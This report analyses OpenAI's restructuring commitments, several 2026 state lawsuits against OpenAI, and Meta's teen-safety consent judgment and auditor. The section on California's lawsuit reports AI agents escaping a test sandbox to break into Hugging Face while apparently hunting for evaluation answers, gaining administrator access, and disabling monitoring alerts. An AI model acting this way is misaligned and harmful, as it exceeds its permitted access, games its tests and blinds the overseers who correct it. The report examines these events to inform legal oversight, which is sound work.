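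| Who appoints the overseer | The Foundation's board | The attorney general chooses the experts |
| Who pays | No clause on members' pay; the company supplies the Foundation with reasonable resources | The Foundation reimburses the cost of reviewing covered changes |
| What the overseer may see | The chair receives what the company's directors receive | Timely information about operations, and all material facts about a covered change |
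| What the overseer can compel | Safeguards and a halt to a release | Nothing directly, but the attorney general can go to court |
| Who reads the reports | No duty to report outside OpenAI | The public receives the company's annual report on its mission |
| How long it lasts | No end date | No end date; ending the agreement takes both sides' consent |

The committee can stop a release, a much stronger power than the FTC gave Facebook's assessor, who can demand facts but not changes. But the committee's members are part-time OpenAI directors. The attorneys general are independent of OpenAI, but they rely mostly on meetings and on what the company tells them. Nobody outside OpenAI checks day to day whether it follows the mission-only rule. The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November 2026 come closer to that, but the memorandum does not require them.

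Not For Private Gain still described one way oversight might increase. Before 2025, the attorneys general could investigate OpenAI's nonprofit if they chose to. The company now meets with them regularly, and they can check whether it keeps specific promises as well as whether directors fulfill their general duties.

The Foundation's control could also weaken over time. It lasts only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. Other stockholders can already remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

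The Foundation also has its own financial interest. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. Clause 8 forbids the committee's members from considering such gains, but the memorandum doesn't require them to record their reasons.

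### The committee's first year

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of betraying the charity. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that it had caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said OpenAI had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

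This sworn testimony suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever management proposes. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why. The committee also existed before the October 2025 agreement, so the delays could have come before it.

The committee's role in later decisions is also hard to trace. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

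### Two boards with mostly the same members

After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance." That reasoning has some merit, because directors who know the business may spot problems that a separate board would miss.

Critics see a conflict of interest. The Foundation's main power over the company is to appoint and remove its directors, but most of the people who hold that power also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that the power means very little if they are loyal mainly to the company. To address the conflict, the memorandum provides for annual training for directors who serve on both boards, covering their separate duties. In July 2026 OpenAI added two more directors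 to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation said that in his government job he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

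The appointment met the deadline, though it may not exactly match California's wording. The clause refers to "at least one current NFP director," NFP being the nonprofit, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. The clause could be read as a promise to take an existing director off the company's board, and OpenAI's description of its structure said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's condition is simpler. It requires two directors who do not serve on both boards, and Christiano and Kolter satisfy it. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, accepted that Christiano met the requirement, but it objected that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards.

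Christiano may make the committee more demanding. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." The committee's work does not yet meet that standard, because hardly any of it is public.

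### Doubts about staff

A few part-time directors would struggle to review the work of thousands of employees without help. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were mostly for grantmaking and general operations. OpenAI said then that the Foundation was looking for an executive director, but Inside Philanthropy reported that it had not named one by the middle of the year.

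At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the OpenAI Foundation had hired employees only a month beforehand and that they worked mainly on grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." Taylor was answering a question about safety research, and a charity can reasonably leave research to its subsidiary. But the Foundation also promised to oversee safety, and it needs people who can do that.

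Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff for the committee. This is weaker than the requirement described in *OpenAI Report Card*, which reads the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The Foundation's board could demand more help and would have the final word, so it is at least partly responsible if the committee is short of staff.

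### Compliance with the other conditions

The first annual report had apparently not come out by early December 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September and expected one soon, since the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The clause sets no exact date, but "at least annually" gives OpenAI little basis for going much beyond a year. The report is the only regular account of OpenAI's progress that the deal entitles the public to see. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the committee has delayed models, what staff it has, and how managers tell it about safety incidents. The clause requires none of these details, so OpenAI could probably satisfy it with a more general account.

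In the same September assessment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found the company compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. It presumed compliance on eight, where it saw no public sign of a breach but had little evidence either way. It was unsure about one, called one partly met, and postponed its ratings on the second director and the annual report. Not For Private Gain is an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, but its eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. For example, nothing is public about the meetings with the attorneys general.

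Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, while Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated that commitment as met. Clause 3 protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so summarizing it differently elsewhere would probably not breach the clause.

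OpenAI has rarely replied to these assessments in detail. When it appointed Christiano, the Foundation credited the two attorneys general with helping strengthen its governance, and said governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions."

### What an attorney general could ask a court to do

The memorandum lists no penalties. Clause 24 sends disputes to San Francisco Superior Court, and clause 27 stops either side from ending the agreement alone. Clause 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights. If OpenAI broke a promise, Bonta could try to enforce the memorandum as a contract, bring a case under charity law, or both.

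In a contract case, Bonta would probably ask for an order making OpenAI do what it promised. Damages would be of little use, because the harm from a missing report is hard to value in money. The court could order OpenAI to publish the report or to hand over the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The nonprofit signed the memorandum but the new company did not sign separately, so Bonta might have to reach the company through the Foundation that controls it.

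A breach of the mission-only rule would be harder to prove than a missed deadline, because the case would depend on what the directors considered. In 2025 *Not For Private Gain* urged the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasoning, made when each important safety decision was taken. It also warned them not to rely only on OpenAI's statements that it was complying.

Under charity law, an attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain gives the example of a committee that allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. In such cases, courts can generally block a transaction, make directors account for their decisions or, in serious cases, remove them. However, judges usually allow directors some latitude on difficult questions, such as whether a model is safe enough to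 release.

Bonta also relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete. If it was not, he could argue that his promise not to object no longer holds. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo the whole restructuring after investors had bought shares, but the threat of a challenge could help Bonta obtain stronger terms.

Those terms could include an independent monitor. The memorandum does not entitle the attorney general to one, but a court might want one to check that OpenAI was obeying its order, or OpenAI might accept one to settle the case. The monitor could compare the committee's minutes with what engineers had reported. Bonta promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom." Neither appears to have sued over the conditions. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the Foundation as well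 as the company, but the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not its charity law.

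## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and the other state suits

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out in July. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, often with access to other computers. At least 11 other states have sued OpenAI since June, mostly over harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. If California wins, the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and possibly appoint an outsider to check that it does.

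### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on those models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

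Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and July 13, and the company estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board during the episode and that roughly 700 later attacked Hugging Face. These figures appear in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

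OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21. In an August report, OpenAI said the agents had been looking for answers to the tasks in their evaluation, so they were apparently trying to cheat on a test rather than damage Hugging Face. OpenAI also said the incident had affected parts of its own research systems. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and monitoring, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

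California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of trouble. In May and June, according to the complaint, the company's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made roughly 17,000 edits to the site DseWiki. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages.

OpenAI and others have identified more attacks since July. The California Attorney General alleges that agents reached foreign government databases containing health information and that a group of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

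### California's two claims

Bonta's first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, a test close to the FTC's. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but that it removed safeguards during testing, broke its internal policies, and carried on despite evidence that its containment was too weak.

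These are mostly claims about existing practice rather than promises, so the state can check them against records. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI claimed to keep constant oversight of its experiments. It can compare that claim with the monitoring records and with the number of days that passed before OpenAI heard from Hugging Face. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which may be more cautious than the state's paraphrase.

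The second claim is public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a condition or activity that interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people at once. The usual examples are pollution or a dangerous building. Bonta argues that unsafe testing has a similar effect, because anyone with a computer connected to the internet now has to guard against OpenAI's experiments. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks.

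According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The admission undermines any suggestion that the July incident was a freak accident, but the public doesn't know how serious most of these incidents were. Briefly opening a website it shouldn't have is a much smaller problem for an agent to cause than breaking into a hospital database.

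The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas incompletely, refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and sending mostly public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI may also have broken its promise in the 2025 memorandum to give the attorney general timely information about its operations.

OpenAI has not publicly answered each allegation. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

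The first point has some truth to it, since Anthropic has reported similar incidents. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask the San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They use the same statute as Bonta, but as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which the attorney general does not have to do. They also cannot collect civil penalties.

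### What California wants the court to do

The title of California's complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Abatement means ending a nuisance or repairing its effects. EconoTimes reports that Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged nuisance, order restoration or disgorgement, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law that he proves at trial. Restoration returns money or property to the people who lost it, while disgorgement takes away the profits made from illegal conduct. Barmann also mentions monetary damages, which the complaint's title does not list.

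Press accounts of the suit do not mention a request for a monitor. Boone reports only that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to "change its ways" and give up profits from the practices. A monitor could still be added later as part of an injunction or settlement.

How the judge counts violations could affect OpenAI's willingness to settle. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers who saw it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a count of more than 200,000 violations in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

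### Receivers, abatement orders and monitors

Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code lets a court make the orders necessary to prevent unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver." A receiver takes control of property or a business and manages it under a judge's supervision. In theory, a receiver could take over OpenAI's testing program and decide which experiments go ahead.

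A judge is very unlikely to appoint a receiver for OpenAI. California judges regard receivership as a drastic remedy and generally prefer a milder one if it would work. OpenAI is a functioning company with many employees and investors, and few receivers would know how to run its experiments. Bonta could instead rely on section 17203's general language about necessary orders and ask the judge to appoint an expert to inspect the test environments and report any escape. OpenAI might object that the statute mentions receivers but not monitors. Bonta could answer that the word "including" makes a receiver only one example, and that a monitor would interfere less with the company.

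Nuisance law offers another route. The complaint cites section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which allows an authorized public body or officer to abate a public nuisance. An abatement order can require a defendant to take corrective steps as well as stop harmful conduct. For OpenAI, the order might require better isolation of experimental models, constant monitoring, and prompt notice to anyone whose systems an agent enters. Someone with technical knowledge would then have to check that OpenAI had carried out these measures.

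California courts have brought in outsiders before, but in rather different circumstances:

- **Housing.** In *City of Santa Monica v. Gonzalez* (2008), the California Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a receiver for a dangerously run-down property whose owner had failed to fix it. The receiver's authority came from the state housing code, and he could arrange repairs or, with the court's approval, demolition.
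- **Lead paint.** In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. It told the trial court to recalculate the fund for removing the paint and hold a hearing on a suitable receiver. The receiver's job would have been to manage money, not to watch the companies, which settled in 2019 for $305 million.
- **Hospitals.** Sutter Health, a large hospital chain, settled an antitrust case that California's attorney general had joined in San Francisco Superior Court. It paid $575 million and accepted a court-approved compliance monitor for at least 10 years.

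Sutter is the most useful precedent for OpenAI, because the monitor checks how a large organization behaves without running it. But Sutter agreed to the monitor, and no California judge in the three cases forced a technical monitor on an unwilling company. Bonta could therefore probably get one more easily through a settlement than after a trial.

| Question | Receiver appointed by a judge | Monitor agreed in a settlement |
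|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A finding that a receiver is necessary | The company's consent, which the judge makes binding |
| Who appoints the overseer | The judge | The method depends on the settlement; Sutter's monitor needed court approval |
| Who pays | Usually the property or business under the receiver's control | Usually the company |
| What the overseer may see | Everything within the receiver's control | The records and staff that the settlement covers |
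| What the overseer can compel | Changes, within limits set by the judge | Usually information, with the state going to court over a refusal |
| Who reads the reports | The judge and the parties, and often the public | The state and the company, plus anyone else the settlement names |
| How long it lasts | Until the judge ends it | A set term, at least 10 years for Sutter |

Even without a monitor, Bonta's lawyers can use the lawsuit to demand documents from OpenAI and question its engineers under oath, and the judge can penalize the company for refusing. This will not provide continuous oversight, and OpenAI will probably ask the judge to keep much of the material confidential. But Bonta could use the evidence to work out what a monitor would need to see.

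### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case is mainly about ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of marketing the chatbot as safe and reliable when it had encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters, and made children dependent on it. Florida argues, for example, that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default."

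The complaint has ten counts. Some allege deceptive and unfair practices under Florida's consumer protection law, including collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. Others allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, partly because he allegedly pushed out GPT-4o in 2024 without enough safety review.

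Florida has asked for:

- permanent injunctions against the illegal practices and against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them
- notice, parental consent and security procedures for data collected from children under 13
- civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation
- damages, including punitive damages
- a ruling that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance

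Florida has not asked for a monitor. Its closest request is for reasonable procedures to protect children's data, because an outsider could check those much as an assessor checks a privacy program under an FTC order. It has also asked for any further relief the court considers appropriate, so the omission does not rule a monitor out.

Florida's case covers OpenAI's safety practices as well as ChatGPT's responses to users. In its design claim, Florida argues that OpenAI could have reduced the danger by following its own scientists' recommendations on safety testing and by keeping the safety research teams it dissolved. If a court agreed, the remedy could cover how OpenAI tests a model before release, which would give a monitor some reason to examine the development process.

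### The October lawsuits, Texas and Oregon

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages word for word, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). But each state filed in its own courts, so, counting Florida's case, nine state courts were considering many of the same claims. A ruling in one state doesn't bind judges in another, so OpenAI could win in Kansas and lose in Montana on the same claim.

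The main claim is that OpenAI described its products as safe without good reason. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted with violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of making its models flattering and humanlike so that users come to depend on them.

The states use some of OpenAI's safety commitments as evidence of deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say OpenAI largely abandoned its nonprofit status and broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states will still have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers.

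All eight suits also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively, and they cite what OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa's case is the closest of the eight to California's because it adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's deceptive practices law and one under a law that protects children online. Texas wants "independent safety reviews," a ban on ChatGPT for minors and $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). No other state is known to have come closer to asking for a monitor. But a review could be much less than a monitorship, since a consultant who tested ChatGPT's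 protections for teenagers just once would arguably meet the requirement.

OpenAI may question Paxton's motives. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, is backing Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Musk's support doesn't make the claims wrong, but it might lead a judge to look more closely at any reviewer Paxton proposed.

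Oregon's attorney general also sued OpenAI over child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, November 17, 2026).

### Child safety and the control of models

A child safety claim is about a product that people use. If a parent lets a teenager use ChatGPT because OpenAI said it was safe, the state can use the parent's decision and the teenager's conversations to show who heard the claim, why it mattered and what happened next.

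California's case is harder to fit into consumer law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, not a product OpenAI was selling, and the harm did not come from Hugging Face believing OpenAI's advertising. Nuisance law helps because it protects people who never dealt with the company. The deception claim still depends on whether OpenAI's customers cared how it ran its experiments.

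The monitor's work would also differ between the two kinds of case. After a child safety settlement, the monitor would probably examine age checks, parental controls and ChatGPT's answers to distressed users. None of that requires access to unreleased models. After a settlement in California's case, the monitor would need to see the sandboxes, the monitoring systems and the records of earlier escapes. OpenAI guards this information more closely, and a mistake by the monitor could expose a security weakness.

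The child safety cases may nonetheless produce an outside overseer sooner. Bernard and Hendrix compare them with the states' claims against Meta, which ended in an August 2026 settlement that includes an independent auditor. OpenAI could accept an auditor for ChatGPT's teenage users and still keep outsiders away from its research. The scope of a settlement therefore matters to anyone who wants a monitor for dangerous models.

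### OpenAI's likely defenses

OpenAI has previewed one defense in a private case. A woman sued the company in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

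OpenAI can make a similar argument in the state cases that involve suicide or violence, where a person's own decision came between the chatbot and the harm. The argument is much weaker against California, because no customer told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had chosen the models and the test conditions. The state also alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it difficult to call such an attack unforeseeable. Those warnings could help OpenAI against the deception claim, since it told the public that the technology was dangerous.

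The nuisance claims face a broader objection, that states are stretching an old doctrine to cover modern products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court accepted this argument and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims, as the lead paint case shows. Bonta's theory is also less of a stretch than Florida's, because he objects to an activity that OpenAI controls and can change, while Florida objects largely to a product that millions of people use in their own ways. OpenAI could still argue that even a serious attack on one company did not interfere with the rights of the general public.

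OpenAI will probably also argue that it has already fixed the problem. California courts generally grant an injunction only if the illegal conduct is likely to continue or recur, and the company's new safeguards and embedded assessments would support its argument. But Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A judge could reasonably conclude from this that OpenAI's improvements need outside checking.

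Free speech and federal law may matter more in the ChatGPT cases. OpenAI could claim First Amendment protection for the chatbot's answers, or rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own AI system writes. Neither defense seems to apply to a claim that OpenAI let its agents break into someone else's servers.

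By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on any of the states' claims, and neither OpenAI nor the states had announced settlement talks. Pusateri's offer to help "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" suggests that OpenAI would prefer rules that also bind its competitors, but a judgment or settlement in Bonta's lawsuit would bind only OpenAI.

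## Meta's 2026 consent judgment and its independent auditor

In August 2026 Meta agreed to let an independent auditor inspect Facebook and Instagram under a court order. The auditor will check how the two apps protect teenagers, not how Meta tests the advanced AI models it also builds. An attorney general could still reuse several of the order's terms against an AI developer, but others depend on app settings, which are much easier to check than the safety of a model.

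### The lawsuit and the settlement

A group of states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (State attorneys general and Meta, 2026) summarizes their claims that Meta had repeatedly misled the public about the dangers of its apps, ignored the risks to young people, and broken a federal privacy law by collecting data from children under 13. Meta maintained that it had acted lawfully. Four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. The Daily Journal reported that a week later they questioned an Instagram design director about a 2023 slide that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Meta settled the next morning, August 26, without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment that day.

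More than 50 attorneys general joined the settlement, including many who had not sued in that court. Meta will pay them up to about $17 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12 billion. The rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas.

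The auditor will mostly check specific requirements. The California Attorney General's Office lists the main ones in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these. Meta must also hide like counts from users under 18 and silence their notifications during school hours. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

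### Choosing the auditor

Meta and a bipartisan committee of no more than six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, so neither side can impose its own choice. This partly answers Neil Getnick's objection to letting companies nominate their own monitors. Meta pays the auditor.

The settlement allows 60 days to choose an auditor. It took effect on August 27, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the deadline was October 26. By early December neither Meta nor the states appeared to have publicly named an auditor, though they may have chosen one without announcing it. If they have not, the auditor will have less chance to catch a badly designed feature before it reaches millions of teenagers, because Meta must make the product changes within six months of the effective date.

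Press reports disagree about how long the auditor will serve. *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (China Daily, 2026) gives ten years, while *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) gives five. Five years appears to be right. The ten-year figure probably comes from Meta's payments, which are spread over ten years, and from the settlement's other terms, most of which also last ten years, according to Meta (2026). Many of the protections will therefore outlast the auditor, and the states will then have to find any breaches themselves.

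### Access, reports and corrections

The auditor begins with a work plan that sets out what to examine. Bansal and Hendrix quote the settlement as giving the auditor access to Meta's staff and systems, and to "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications." The raw data is especially useful for checking Meta's own figures. If Meta reports that the overnight block works for 99% of teenagers, the auditor can recalculate the figure from the usage logs and include accounts that Meta left out because it had wrongly classed their owners as adults.

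JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) noted that the access excludes legally privileged material. Privilege mainly protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. The exception is normal, and the Federal Trade Commission's Facebook order has one too, but it can cover a lot of material if a company asks its lawyers to run internal investigations. The underlying facts, such as the usage logs, generally don't become privileged just because a lawyer has looked at them.

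The auditor writes a draft report and then a final one. The draft gives Meta a chance to correct factual errors and to press for softer wording. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states' committee at any time, so Meta cannot keep a serious problem from the states by arguing over a draft.

If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Suppose the auditor discovers that teenagers can escape the overnight block by changing the time zone on their phones. If that counts as a material weakness, Meta must plan a correction, but it can choose a different solution from the one the auditor prefers. If the block still doesn't work, the states can go to court, where they would argue that Meta broke its promise to block overnight use, not that it refused to follow the auditor's advice.

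A judge has the final word on whether Meta is honoring the settlement, though the auditor's findings will shape what the states believe. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, wrote that the auditor, working with the committee, "will decide" the question, which is true only in a practical sense. According to JURIST, the courts that enter the consent judgments keep the power to enforce them, and private individuals get no right to sue over a breach. A parent who discovers that the block has failed can complain to an attorney general but cannot sue Meta under the settlement.

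### Gaps in the audit

Meta also accepted an injunction against false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features for teenagers, but the auditor does not check whether Meta obeys it. This gap is surprising because deception was central to the states' case. If Meta advertised that its age checks catch nearly every child under 13, the auditor might well have the data to show that the claim was wrong, but testing it would not be part of the audit. The auditor could perhaps raise the concern with the committee. Otherwise the states would have to notice the advertisement and investigate it themselves.

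Meta's auditor produces executive summaries for publication, but the states must keep the full reports confidential. Jeff Allen, cofounder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification of Meta's statements was important, but objected that parents would probably not see the data and so could not judge for themselves whether the apps were safe enough. For example, the auditor might report in a summary that Meta met its obligations on contact between teenagers and strangers without revealing how often dangerous contact still happened.

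AI chatbots inside the apps also appear to fall outside the settlement's specific rules. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who did not join the settlement, told Gioino that he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. The time limits may incidentally restrict chatbot use, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at night presumably can't use a chatbot inside it. But the auditor has no chatbot rule to test, and so has little reason to examine the only part of Meta's AI business that the teenagers in this case are likely to encounter.

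### Whether the audit will protect teenagers

Supporters expect the settlement to work because of the auditor. Haley Hinkle, policy counsel at the child advocacy group Fairplay, told Bansal and Hendrix that the auditor would ensure that the protections "are actually effective." The Wisconsin Department of Justice said that the auditor and the states' committee would regularly assess whether Meta had introduced the features and whether they worked. The slide about accepting fines helps the supporters' case, because a company that treats a fine as a cost of doing business might behave differently if an outsider can find a breach early and the states can quickly go back to a judge.

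However, Meta isn't necessarily in breach if the auditor finds a feature ineffective. For instance, the settlement requires prompts that encourage teenagers to take a break. If the auditor found that the prompts appear as promised but nearly everyone dismisses them, Meta would still have complied, and the auditor could only recommend something better.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be required to achieve results. He argued that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience, because it "cannot be what Meta says it is." His proposal would address the weakness more directly than giving the auditor more access, but it would be much harder to negotiate. Meta and the states would have to agree on how to measure harm, what level was acceptable, and how much of it came from Meta rather than TikTok or problems at home.

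Fairplay also regretted that the settlement doesn't require Meta to turn off, by default, the recommendation algorithms that can connect children to predators. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalized recommendations. The auditor can check that this option exists and works, but it can't enforce a default that the states didn't obtain. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, defended such compromises, telling Gioino that the parties should not allow "the perfect to be the enemy of the good."

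### New Mexico's order

New Mexico took its own case against Meta to judgment and won protections that the other states did not, but it did not get a monitor. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. According to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, the jury counted one violation for each person under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if informed.

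Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. On August 6 he ruled that it had, and ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention and to change how its apps work for teenagers in the state. Meta must ban romantic or sexualized conversations between its chatbots and users under 18, and limit those users to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

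The state had also asked for a Child Safety Monitor. At trial, a compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow the development of new safety features (Salvatore 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). This argument has some force if engineers must wait for an outsider's permission before each change. It is weaker against an auditor who reviews features and makes non-binding recommendations. Meta accepted such an auditor three months later.

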